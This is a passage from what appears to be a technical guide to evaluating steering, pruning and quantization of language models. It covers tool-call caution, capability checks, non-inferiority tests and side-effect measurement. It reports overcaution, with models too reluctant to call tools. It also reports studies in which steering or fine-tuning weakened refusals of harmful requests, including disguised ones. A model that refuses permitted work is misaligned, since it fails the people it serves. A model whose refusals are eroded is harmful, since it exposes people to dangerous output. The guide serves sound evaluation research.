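Suppose a patch adds 2 to the logit difference (A minus B), and no other answer is possible. If the difference starts at 0, the probability of A rises from 50% to 88%. If it starts at −6, the probability rises only from 0.2% to 1.8%, which would be easy to overlook. The logit difference is therefore the better measure for testing many small components, since each may be too weak on its own to make an unlikely answer likely. It should be reported with the combined probability of A and B, for the same reason as in steering.

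### Sensitivity and criterion

Some of the most important preferences are between acting and holding back, such as whether to call a software tool. These decisions have a right answer, so accuracy measures them, but it doesn't separate two kinds of error. The model may fail to distinguish cases where it should act from cases where it shouldn't, or it may distinguish them but still act too rarely or too often.

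Signal detection theory separates the two. A hit is acting when the model should, and a false alarm is acting when it shouldn't. If *H* and *F* are the rates of hits and false alarms, then

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 80% becomes 0.84. Sensitivity measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion measures how much evidence it needs before it acts, so a positive value means that it is cautious.

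Suppose a model should act in half of the cases, and an intervention has this effect:

| | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Rate of acting | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Changed model | 88% | 32% | 78% | 60% | 1.64 | −0.35 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case, falls by only 2 points. But in 1,000 cases, the changed model acts 100 more times than the baseline, and 60 of those extra actions are mistakes. Its sensitivity has barely changed, while its log-odds of acting have risen by about 0.6 for both kinds of case, so its preference has shifted towards acting in general.

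### When models decide to act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy on When2Call, a test of when to call a tool, but made opposite errors. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and rarely called the tool, even when it should have. Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64 and called the tool in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

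A criterion measured on one benchmark is hard to compare with one from another, because it depends on the mix of cases. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote 1,880 questions with a common scale of evidence. Each describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The evidence score is the number of steps by which the tool would bring the situation closer to normal. For example, a humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. They fitted each model's answers with the curve

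P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(score − *τ*)))

The slope *a* is the sensitivity, and the criterion *τ* is the score at which the model is equally likely to answer Yes or No. Without step-by-step reasoning, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well were too cautious.

Some of this apparent caution was a bias towards the word "No". To separate caution from this bias, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means that the model should act. As with the two orders of a pair, the average of the two results gives the model's caution, and half the difference gives its bias towards a word. The bias towards "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution in 4 of the 16 models they tested this way. The other 12 were still cautious after the bias was removed. Yes-or-no tests have also missed effects of knowledge editing, so evaluators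 should include questions in other formats.

The study then changed the criterion on purpose. On When2Call, steering had these effects on three of the five models in the main test:

| Model | Rate of calling the tool | Criterion *c* | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% to 55% | 0.39 to −0.13 | −3.2 points |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% to 29% | 0.78 to 0.59 | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% to 60% | −0.18 to −0.32 | −2.2 points |

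Mistral called the tool about 50% more often, while its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. In these three models, steering shifted the criterion at least three times as far as random vectors of the same size did. Across a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only 4 passed both the random-vector control and another that removed the influence of related vectors, such as one for refusal. Dong and colleagues chose a steering strength that kept sensitivity (*d*′) within 25% of its original value, so this experiment isn't evidence that steering normally leaves sensitivity unchanged.

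Dong and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the two can change separately. They trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies, then tested them on new situations and tools. All four became more ready to act, although the change in one was not quite significant. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of them. A further test ruled out a change in *a* of more than 0.12 for two of the models but was inconclusive for the other two. When they trained the models on the correct answers instead, sensitivity rose in all four, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points.

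The criterion *τ* also depends on sensitivity. Dong and colleagues found that it closely tracked *c* divided by *d*′, so a model that becomes better at telling the cases apart can appear less cautious on this scale even if *c* stays the same. The exact value of *τ* is also doubtful, since the models responded to whether the tool would help but hardly at all to how much it would help. In 9 of the 21 models, the rate of Yes answers stayed below 50% at every score, so *τ* marks a point where only the fitted curve crosses 50%.

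A model's criterion on these questions also poorly predicted its criterion elsewhere. Across models, the correlation with *c* on When2Call was −0.01. But fine-tuning that made a model readier to act on the physical questions also made it readier to act on all the other benchmarks. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where the model had been too cautious. Where it had already been too eager, balanced accuracy mostly stayed level or fell by up to four points, though in one case it fell by about ten.

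## Check that capability was preserved

How much a model differs from its baseline does not reliably show how well it still works. The two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B, for example, had the same KL divergence but very different maths scores. A capability check tests performance directly by giving the baseline and the modified model tasks that the intervention should not have affected, then comparing their scores. It covers only ability, so a steered model can pass and still have become less safe.

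### Choosing the tasks

A check can only find a loss if the score has room to fall. A model that gets 27% of four-option questions right is close to guessing, so more damage barely lowers its score. Very easy questions also tend to miss losses, because the model's top option leads the next by a wide margin and only a large disturbance changes the answer.

*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports how one pruned reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, did on three sets of maths problems:

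| Problems | Change in accuracy | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | −1.9 points | +107% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty) | −3.1 points | +15.5% |
| AIME (a hard competition) | −14.0 points | +24.8% |

Someone who tested only the grade-school problems would have missed most of the loss. Unless they counted tokens, they would also have missed that the model now wrote twice as much to solve those problems. Similarly, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* that quantization reduced accuracy up to four times as much on AIME as on GSM8K.

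Some of the tasks should require long responses, since a multiple-choice test may require only a one-letter answer. *UniComp* (2026) found that a pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept 83.66% of its original performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40.15% on reasoning.

The other tasks used to check capability should be close to the intervention's target, where unintended damage is most likely. After an intervention that removes knowledge of dangerous biology, an ordinary biology exam is a better check than a history exam.

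### What perplexity missed in LLM-KICK

By 2023, several methods could prune half of a model's weights with little change in perplexity. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the models also kept their abilities. Their benchmark, LLM-KICK, combines existing tests of factual knowledge, reading, summarising and conversation. They applied it to compressed versions of Vicuna, a family of chat models, and accepted a version if it lost no more than 5% of the original's performance.

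Perplexity changed little until they had removed 45% to 60% of the weights. Most abilities failed much earlier:

| Task | Share of weights removed before the loss passed 5% |
|---|---|
| Factual questions | 20% to 25% |
| Conversation, scored by GPT-4 | About 25% |
| MMLU | 20% to 40% |
| Factual questions with relevant documents in the prompt | About 40% (7B model) or 50% (13B) |

The compressed models still wrote fluently but got facts wrong. Supplying documents helped, so the models had kept much of their ability to find an answer in a text even when they could no longer recall it.

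Perplexity may barely rise after such a loss because only a few tokens in a text depend on a particular fact. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token article depend on it, and pruning cuts the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.05. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only 2.3%.

The exact limits apply to models and methods from 2023. Jaiswal and colleagues found that even 8-bit quantization lowered performance on factual questions by 8% to 10%. Liu and colleagues later found almost no loss at 8 bits, but they tested reasoning, not factual recall. The problem with perplexity remains. *SemanticFold* (2026) compresses the internal sequence that a model processes. In one of its versions of Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity improved from 14.56 to 12.72 while accuracy fell from 41.0% to 30.3%.

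### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Compressed reasoning models often fail because they don't stop reasoning. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026). Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while the average length of its reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

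They then had GPT-5 sort the errors. The model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 19 of its 72 errors before quantization and 139 of its 265 errors afterwards, which accounts for 120 of the 193 extra errors. Some of these right answers may be luck, because reasoning more than four times as long passes through more possible answers. But lowering the logits of 50 words such as "Wait" and "But" removed up to 58% of the errors where the model abandoned a right answer and raised accuracy, while lowering the logits of random tokens did not reduce these errors. So at least part of the model's ability survived quantization.

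Nguyen, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found the same failure in pruned models. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the MATH-500 problems that it had solved before pruning:

| | 50% of weights removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| No answer within 16,384 tokens | 3.8% | 16.8% |
| Wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy among finished responses | 95.3% | 93.5% |

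Almost all of the extra failures at 60% are unfinished responses. The last row probably makes the pruned model look better than it is, since the model may fail to finish harder problems more often. Some of the losses are also noise, because the test included only problems the original had solved, and a second run of the original would probably have missed a few of them too.

On AIME problems from 2025, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut the share of unfinished responses from 42.5% to 12.5% at 50% pruning, but accuracy hardly changed. On MATH-500, 41.4% of the unfinished responses at 60% pruning already contained the right answer, typically in the first 13% of the text.

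Teacher forcing alone would have missed this failure. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the 60%-pruned model on the original model's correct solutions, it gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of 0.92 at the correct position. When it generated its own responses, it often looped and never produced the marker. At 70% pruning, the probability fell to 0.04, so the model had also largely lost the ability to predict where the reasoning should end.

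### Lost ability or a different way of answering

A lower score may mean that the model can't do the task any more. It may also mean that the model answers in a different format, refuses, or needs a clearer request. The evaluator can separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Read the failed responses and score them again with a second extraction rule. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% this way, without changing a token of its responses.
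2. Count refusals and unfinished responses separately from wrong answers.
3. Reword the request, state the required format, or add a few worked examples.
4. Offer the answer as one of several options, or sample the model several times.

Both models should get the same help, because clearer prompts often improve the baseline too. If the performance gap between the models closes, the changed model probably kept the ability.

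Suppose the baseline gets 80 of 100 chemistry questions right. The changed model gets 50 right and 15 wrong, and refuses 35. If rewording the questions cuts the refusals to 5 and raises the score to 75, most of the loss came from refusals. If the model instead answers the reworded questions but gets them wrong, it has probably lost knowledge. If it refuses every wording, its responses don't show whether it kept the knowledge, but the evaluator may still be able to compare the probabilities it gives to a set of possible answers.

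Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, applied several of these steps to Qwen3-8B after pruning half its weights. They asked it factual questions in nine languages. Pruning lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. On 39% of the Swahili questions that the original model answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice, the pruned model failed to write the answer but still picked it from four options.

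Guessing explains some of those successes, because a model with no knowledge would pick the right option a quarter of the time. The probabilities are stronger evidence. Where the pruned model failed to write an answer but could still pick it, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth in the vocabulary. Sampling often recovered such answers:

| | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Right under greedy decoding | 46.9% | 37.8% |
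| Right in at least one of 10 samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

One worked example also reduced the gap in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. But in Bengali and Telugu, sampling recovered only 12% of the failed answers, so Wen and colleagues suspect that pruning did more lasting damage there.

Even when the right answer can be recovered, the loss still matters because a user who asks once, in the ordinary way, gets the wrong answer. If the ability is still present, though, a better prompt or a different decoding setting may be enough to restore it.

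### Right answers in the wrong language

Accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse at the task its users set. The edit to Qwen2.5-7B's activations described in the first section raised accuracy, but many responses were no longer in the language of the question. Punglia and colleagues therefore use joint accuracy, the share of responses that are both correct and in the language of the question.

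The evaluator has to check whether each response is both correct and in the right language, because the separate scores don't determine the joint one. After the edit, 65.75% of responses were correct and 80.58% were in the right language, so joint accuracy could have been anywhere from 46.33% to 65.75%. It was 53.82%, down from 62.62% before the edit. The other 11.93% of responses with correct answers were in the wrong language.

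Punglia and colleagues tested 37 versions of the edit. Twelve raised accuracy, but only three raised joint accuracy. The best of these three raised joint accuracy to 64.22%. It weakened the language signal along a single direction in the activations of the middle layers and strengthened it along that direction in the later layers. They chose this version using the same problems they tested it on, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

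The 512-token limit on responses may explain part of the rise in accuracy, because it cut off 78.8% of the unedited model's responses in Telugu and 36.8% in Bengali. A model that switches to English usually needs fewer tokens, so it may reach its answer before the limit.

A model can stop answering in the right language while still being able to do so. When Punglia and colleagues gave another model, GLM-Z1, its worked examples in English, its joint accuracy fell from 70.4% to 14.7%. An explicit instruction to answer in the language of the problem brought it back to 72.5%, and a second run gave similar results.

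Evaluators can build a joint score for any other requirement, such as a correct answer within a length limit or a correct program in the requested programming language.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can miss a large loss of ability, yet many reports cite the lack of a significant difference as evidence that an intervention preserved a model's ability. At one level of compression in *SemanticFold*, accuracy fell by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval from −15.3 to +4.3. The fall isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 15 points.

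A non-inferiority test asks whether the data exclude a loss that would matter:

1. Before running the test, set the margin, the largest loss you would accept.
2. Test both models on the same questions and calculate the paired interval for the change in accuracy.
3. Claim that the intervention preserved the ability only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

With a margin of 1 point, the two kinds of test can disagree in both directions:

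| 95% interval for the change | Significant fall? | Loss of 1 point excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| −2.7 to +2.3 points | No | No |
| −0.7 to +0.3 points | No | Yes |
| −0.8 to −0.2 points | Yes | Yes |
| −3.0 to −1.4 points | Yes | No |

The top row is the earlier example with 1,000 questions, where 15.8% of the answers flipped and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. To exclude a loss of 1 point, the interval can extend only 0.8 points below the observed fall. That requires

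*N* = 1.96² × 0.158 / 0.008² ≈ 9,500 questions

Some researchers use a 90% interval instead, which would need about 6,700 questions and corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model whose true loss equals the margin. Even if the true fall is 0.2 points, the observed fall will be larger about half the time, so a new test needs about 19,400 questions to give the model an 80% chance of passing with the 95% interval. The test needs far fewer questions when fewer answers flip. If only 2% flipped, 1,200 questions would be enough to exclude the loss in the example.

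Singh calculated how many questions it takes to show equivalence, meaning that accuracy has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin. With a 2-point margin and typical flip rates, it takes 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, a harder science test. GPQA needs fewer because compression flips fewer of its answers (4.8%, compared with 14.0% on MMLU).

These numbers are somewhat too low. Singh planned for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. The formula gives an 80% chance of excluding a loss, but equivalence also requires excluding a gain, and the chance of excluding both is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 40% more questions.

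Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim. Readers therefore can't check these claims, though they may still be true.

The margin has to be chosen before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterward can decide the result. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 programming tasks, and discloses that this margin was chosen after seeing the data. Two model sizes failed the test with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Both would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

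A reasonable margin depends on the baseline's error rate as well as the model's use. If a model is right 95% of the time, a 1-point loss means 20% more errors. An evaluator who drops questions to save time also needs to adjust the margin. A 1-point loss on MMLU-Pro is about 120 questions, which is 1.9 points on Kübler and colleagues' shortened version.

### Checking that steered text still makes sense

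Strong steering can make a model repeat itself or write broken sentences, and a test that requires only an option letter may not reveal this. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured these failures in several ways. They gave Llama-3.3-70B prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

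| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | Another model rates fluency, structure and grammar from 0 to 100 | A fluent wrong answer can score well |
| Similarity to the baseline | A program compares the meaning of steered and unsteered responses | A good response can differ from the baseline's |
| Baseline's cross-entropy | The unsteered model's average negative log probability for each token of the steered text | Predictable text scores well, and intended changes score badly |
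| Repetition | A program counts sentences or phrases that recur from earlier turns | Repetition also rises in ordinary long conversations |

In one comparison of steering methods, researchers chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping at least 90% of the baseline coherence score. Even at that strength, the simplest method, which adds the same vector at every token, lowered performance on MMLU and two tests of open-ended responses. It also produced the most repetition over several turns. Capability tests and longer conversations are therefore still needed when single responses score well for coherence.

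Two other methods steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest or dismissive side of a boundary. They generally did less damage. One still reduced Llama's capability when steering towards honesty, because it also altered the activations for many neutral questions, which lay near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it.

Measuring coherence by the likelihood the baseline assigns to a response requires no judge, but bad text can score well. Suppose a steered model repeats one sentence, and the baseline gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy is 0.11 nats per token. A sensible response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.3 gets a much worse score of 1.20 nats per token.

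The measure also penalises interventions that work as intended. If steering makes a polite model blunt, the unsteered model will give the blunt responses a low probability even when they are clear. Herbster and colleagues partly avoided this by scoring the text with the unsteered model after prompting it for the intended behaviour, but many interventions have no such prompt. Scoring with an unrelated model removes the dependence on the baseline, but repetitive text would still score well, so the evaluator should also count repetitions and read a sample of the responses.

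## Look for changes nobody intended

An off-target effect is an unintended change in behaviour caused by the intervention. Capability checks detect only the effects that reduce ability. A model steered to write shorter answers could keep all its exam scores and still become less likely to express uncertainty.

An evaluator can look for unintended changes in two ways. One is to draw up a fixed list of behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user, and measure each before and after the intervention. This makes models easy to compare, but it misses changes in any behaviour that nobody thought to list. The other is to collect responses to the same prompts from the original and modified models, and search them for differences without naming any in advance. This can reveal changes the evaluator didn't expect, but it also turns up differences that are due to chance, so the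 evaluator has to test each apparent difference on new responses.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering a model towards one behaviour affects 66 others. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in five steps:

1. For each behaviour, average the model's activations on prompts that express it and on prompts that suppress it. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector.
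2. Keep the vector only if adding it changes the behaviour it was built for. In each Gemma model 52 vectors passed, and in Qwen 47.
3. Find the range of strengths at which the model still writes normal text. Generate four responses to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within that range.
4. Have a separate model score every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
5. Fit a straight line to each behaviour's score as the strength rises. The size of the effect is the change in score along that line from one end of the range to the other.

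A side effect can only appear on prompts that give the behaviour a chance to occur, so the prompts include vague requests, coding problems, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline harmful requests.

The result is a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For Gemma-3-4B it has 52 × 66 = 3,432 entries, excluding each vector's effect on its own behaviour. If steering had no side effects, about 172 of these would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore held the false discovery rate at 5%. This rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

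Between 33% and 50% of the entries were significant, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007 points, so the effects don't come from disturbing the activations in general. The number of side effects also varied widely with the behaviour being steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected 9.

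The thirty side effects overlap, and a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Steering that makes a model elaborate more also raises its scores for initiative and depth of explanation, and lowers its score for concision. Longer responses alone explain at most 19% of the measured effects. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern, so an evaluator can't attribute the whole matrix to how much the model writes.

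All these scores depend on a language model's judgement. A second judge from another family agreed closely with the first on individual scores (a rank correlation of 0.93). Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts correlated at 0.73 to 0.86, so the broad picture is repeatable. However, neither check would detect a bias that both judges share, such as treating any long answer as thorough.

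### Side effects on safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built their list from 17 existing datasets in seven areas:

| Area | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Whether the model answers harmful requests |
| Bias | Stereotyped answers, and agreement with toxic statements about groups |
| Hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text, and inventing facts |
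| Social behaviours | Flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human traits, prolonging the conversation |
| Reasoning | Simple and expert-level questions |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, and changing the sense of an opinion while rewording it |
| Normative judgement | Moral dilemmas, and choices between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions |

They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each experiment had one aim, which was to make the model answer more harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then ran the tests in all the other areas and summarised the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

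entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If the score on one test rises by 10 points and the score on another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Like a flip rate, entanglement measures how much changed but not whether it improved, so the individual test scores are still necessary.

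Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The largest drop in a social behaviour was 76%. An evaluator who ran only the reasoning tests would have missed nearly all of these changes.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model, so side effects found in one model are a poor guide to the details in another. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's choices towards left-leaning opinions and Llama's towards right-leaning ones. Steering Llama to answer harmful requests also made it much more biased and worse at moral dilemmas, but steering Qwen to do the same had negligible effects of this kind.

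Siu and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence can screen out bad vectors. Their standard procedure rejects vectors that change the model's next-token distributions too much on harmless instructions. Without this screen, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. The screen is therefore a useful first check, but it isn't sufficient, because the changes in social behaviour occurred with it in place.

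Another way to limit side effects is conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the prompt resembles those the vector was made for. This usually kept the intended effect and reduced entanglement, but there were exceptions. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama this way to stop it contradicting supplied texts, it began to answer some harmful requests and became far more biased.

### Weaker refusals behind a steady MMLU score

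Many chat models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to refuse fewer of these requests, using five methods. They then measured general ability with MMLU and grade-school maths, and used a separate safety model to score the responses to requests that really were harmful. The methods in this comparison were all designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Here are five of the 20 combinations, with the unsteered score first and then the change in points:

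| Model and steering method | MMLU | Grade-school maths | Safety on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 55%, 0 | 45%, +2 | 97%, −10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, difference in means | 49%, +1 | 31%, +1 | 95%, −8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, partial orthogonalisation | 49%, +2 | 31%, +4 | 95%, +1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, difference in means | 29%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 92%, +4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised steering vector | 62%, −29 | 19%, −17 | 88%, +5 |

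In the first two rows, general ability held while safety fell. In the third row, another method avoided the safety loss in the same model, so the loss was not inevitable. In the last row, Qwen lost nearly half its MMLU score while its safety score rose. Its fluency also collapsed, and incoherent text is rarely harmful, so the higher safety score may be a result of the damage.

Gemma's flat scores are weak evidence about its ability. It was close to guessing on MMLU, and it scored zero in maths mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7 points on MMLU under one method and 8 under another. Neither loss was statistically significant with 500 questions, but the true loss could still be well beyond any margin an evaluator would normally accept.

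Safety on plainly worded harmful requests fell significantly in only 4 of the 20 combinations. When Goyal and Daumé disguised the requests, as a determined user might, safety fell in all 20, by 5 to 30 points. Someone who tested only plain requests would have missed the drop in most of these steered models.

Refusals can weaken even when the aim has nothing to do with safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three chat models in two ways. One vector made them more willing to comply with requests, and the other made them write in JSON, a format for structured data. Both worked on harmless prompts. For example, the share of Gemma-7B's responses in valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. Two automatic judges then measured how often the models refused plainly worded harmful requests:

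| Model | Judge | Unsteered | Steered to comply | Steered to write JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | First | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B | Second | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | First | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | Second | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | First | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma-7B | Second | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Every refusal rate fell, but the judges disagreed about Llama-3-8B. One counted refusals in 25% of the unsteered model's responses and the other in 86%. An evaluator who scored the baseline with one judge and the steered model with the other could have mistaken the difference between judges for an effect of steering. The JSON vector's effect is less certain than the compliance vector's, because the second judge found that the JSON vector lowered refusal rates by only 3 to 5 points.

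A different test checked whether the responses were actually harmful. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 2% of 400 plain requests before compliance steering and to 38.5% afterwards. Xiong and colleagues traced the change to the start of the response, where the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models was largest. The first few tokens usually determine whether the model refuses or begins to answer. Averaging the KL divergence over a long response would make this early difference look smaller.

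The compliance vector came entirely from harmless requests, so nothing in its construction distinguished them from harmful ones. Xiong and colleagues made a second vector by pairing harmless requests with compliance and harmful ones with refusal. The share of harmful responses was 4% without steering, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. With the new vector, the model still refused fewer harmless requests than it did without steering, so the side effect was largely avoidable once measured.

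Fine-tuning can have similar effects. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. Gilg and colleagues describe a more extreme case, although their training data were far from harmless. After they fine-tuned a Qwen model on a sadist's responses, it came to favour harmful tasks while its benchmark scores held steady.

### When the flat benchmark score is doubtful

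The claim that steering leaves ability intact is only as good as the benchmark runs behind it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards or away from traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. On plainly worded harmful requests, the share of unsafe responses typically moved by less than 15 points, up for some traits and down for others. They describe general performance as virtually unchanged, on the basis of MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall:

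| Model | Unsteered MMLU | Largest change on MMLU | Largest change on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6% | 0.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1% | 12.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2% | 3.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Llama 7B | 59.6% | 8.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 0.0 points | 1.1 points |

The description fits three of the Qwen models on MMLU, but not Llama, which lost up to 8.5 points, or Qwen 7B, whose score fell in some cases and rose by as much as 12.3 points in others. Qwen 7B also scored 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B before any steering, which suggests a problem with how its answers were read. Gemma's score stayed at 22.0%, but that is below the 25% expected from guessing.

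The TriviaQA results are also odd, because all four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, under all six steering settings. Steering that changes MMLU scores by 12 points would normally flip at least a few answers on another test. A score that never changes may mean that the steering wasn't active during the test, which an evaluator can check by comparing the responses across settings.

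### Predicting side effects from the vectors

Measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 responses per model. A common shortcut is to compare steering vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, a new vector that points against the model's refusal vector seems likely to weaken refusals.

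Li and colleagues found that, on plain harmful requests, similarity to the refusal vector accounted for 61% to 92% of the variation in how much a model's steering vectors affected safety. But when they removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal vector, the average change in unsafe responses shrank by only 6% to 25%, so the vectors must affect refusals mostly in some other way.

Ong and colleagues, however, found no positive correlation in their matrix between a steering vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal. They steered around 50 behaviours per model, whereas Li and colleagues used nine traits. They also scored refusal on a four-point scale over many kinds of prompt, while Li and colleagues counted unsafe responses to clearly harmful requests. Either difference could explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, low similarity to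 the refusal vector is weak evidence that a steering vector is safe.

Cosine similarity can't fully account for side effects in general, because it is the same in both directions, while the effect of steering A on B can have the opposite sign to the effect of steering B on A. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviours where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

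Ong and colleagues forecast side effects using only text from the unsteered model. They estimate how a vector added at one layer will alter the activations at later layers, then use those activations to predict the change in each behaviour. For the major side effects it flagged, their method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests.

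### Searching without a list

A fixed list would never include "describes entertainers as Soviet politicians", which is one of the changes that Pope and colleagues found in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method has seven steps:

1. **Group the prompts.** Collect a large set of prompts and sort them into groups with similar meanings.
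2. **Match the responses.** Give both models the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and let them answer freely.
3. **Split the prompts.** Use some prompts in each group to look for differences and hold back the rest. All responses to one prompt stay on the same side of the split.
4. **Propose a difference.** Show a language model 20 responses from each model and ask it to describe how their content differs. Each group of prompts produces one such hypothesis.
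5. **Test it blind.** Show a second language model the hypothesis and one held-out response, with its prompt but without saying which model wrote it. The second model gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the response fits the description of the original model.
6. **Control false discoveries.** Keep the hypotheses whose scores separate the two models better than chance, after allowing for the number tested.
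7. **Summarise.** Have a language model pick out the themes that recur among the surviving hypotheses.

The split in step 3 matters because two sets of 20 responses will always differ in some way. If three of the original model's responses happen to mention dogs, the hypothesis may be that that model talks more about animals. That difference will usually disappear in responses to new prompts.

Pope and colleagues summarise the scores from step 5 by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen response from the original model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the changed model. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that the hypothesis separates the two models perfectly. With *N* held-out responses, half from each model, the smallest AUC that counts as significant is about

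0.5 + *z* / √(3*N*)

where *z* is 1.645 for a single one-sided test at the 5% level. That gives 0.587 for 120 responses and 0.547 for 400, so testing more responses reveals subtler differences.

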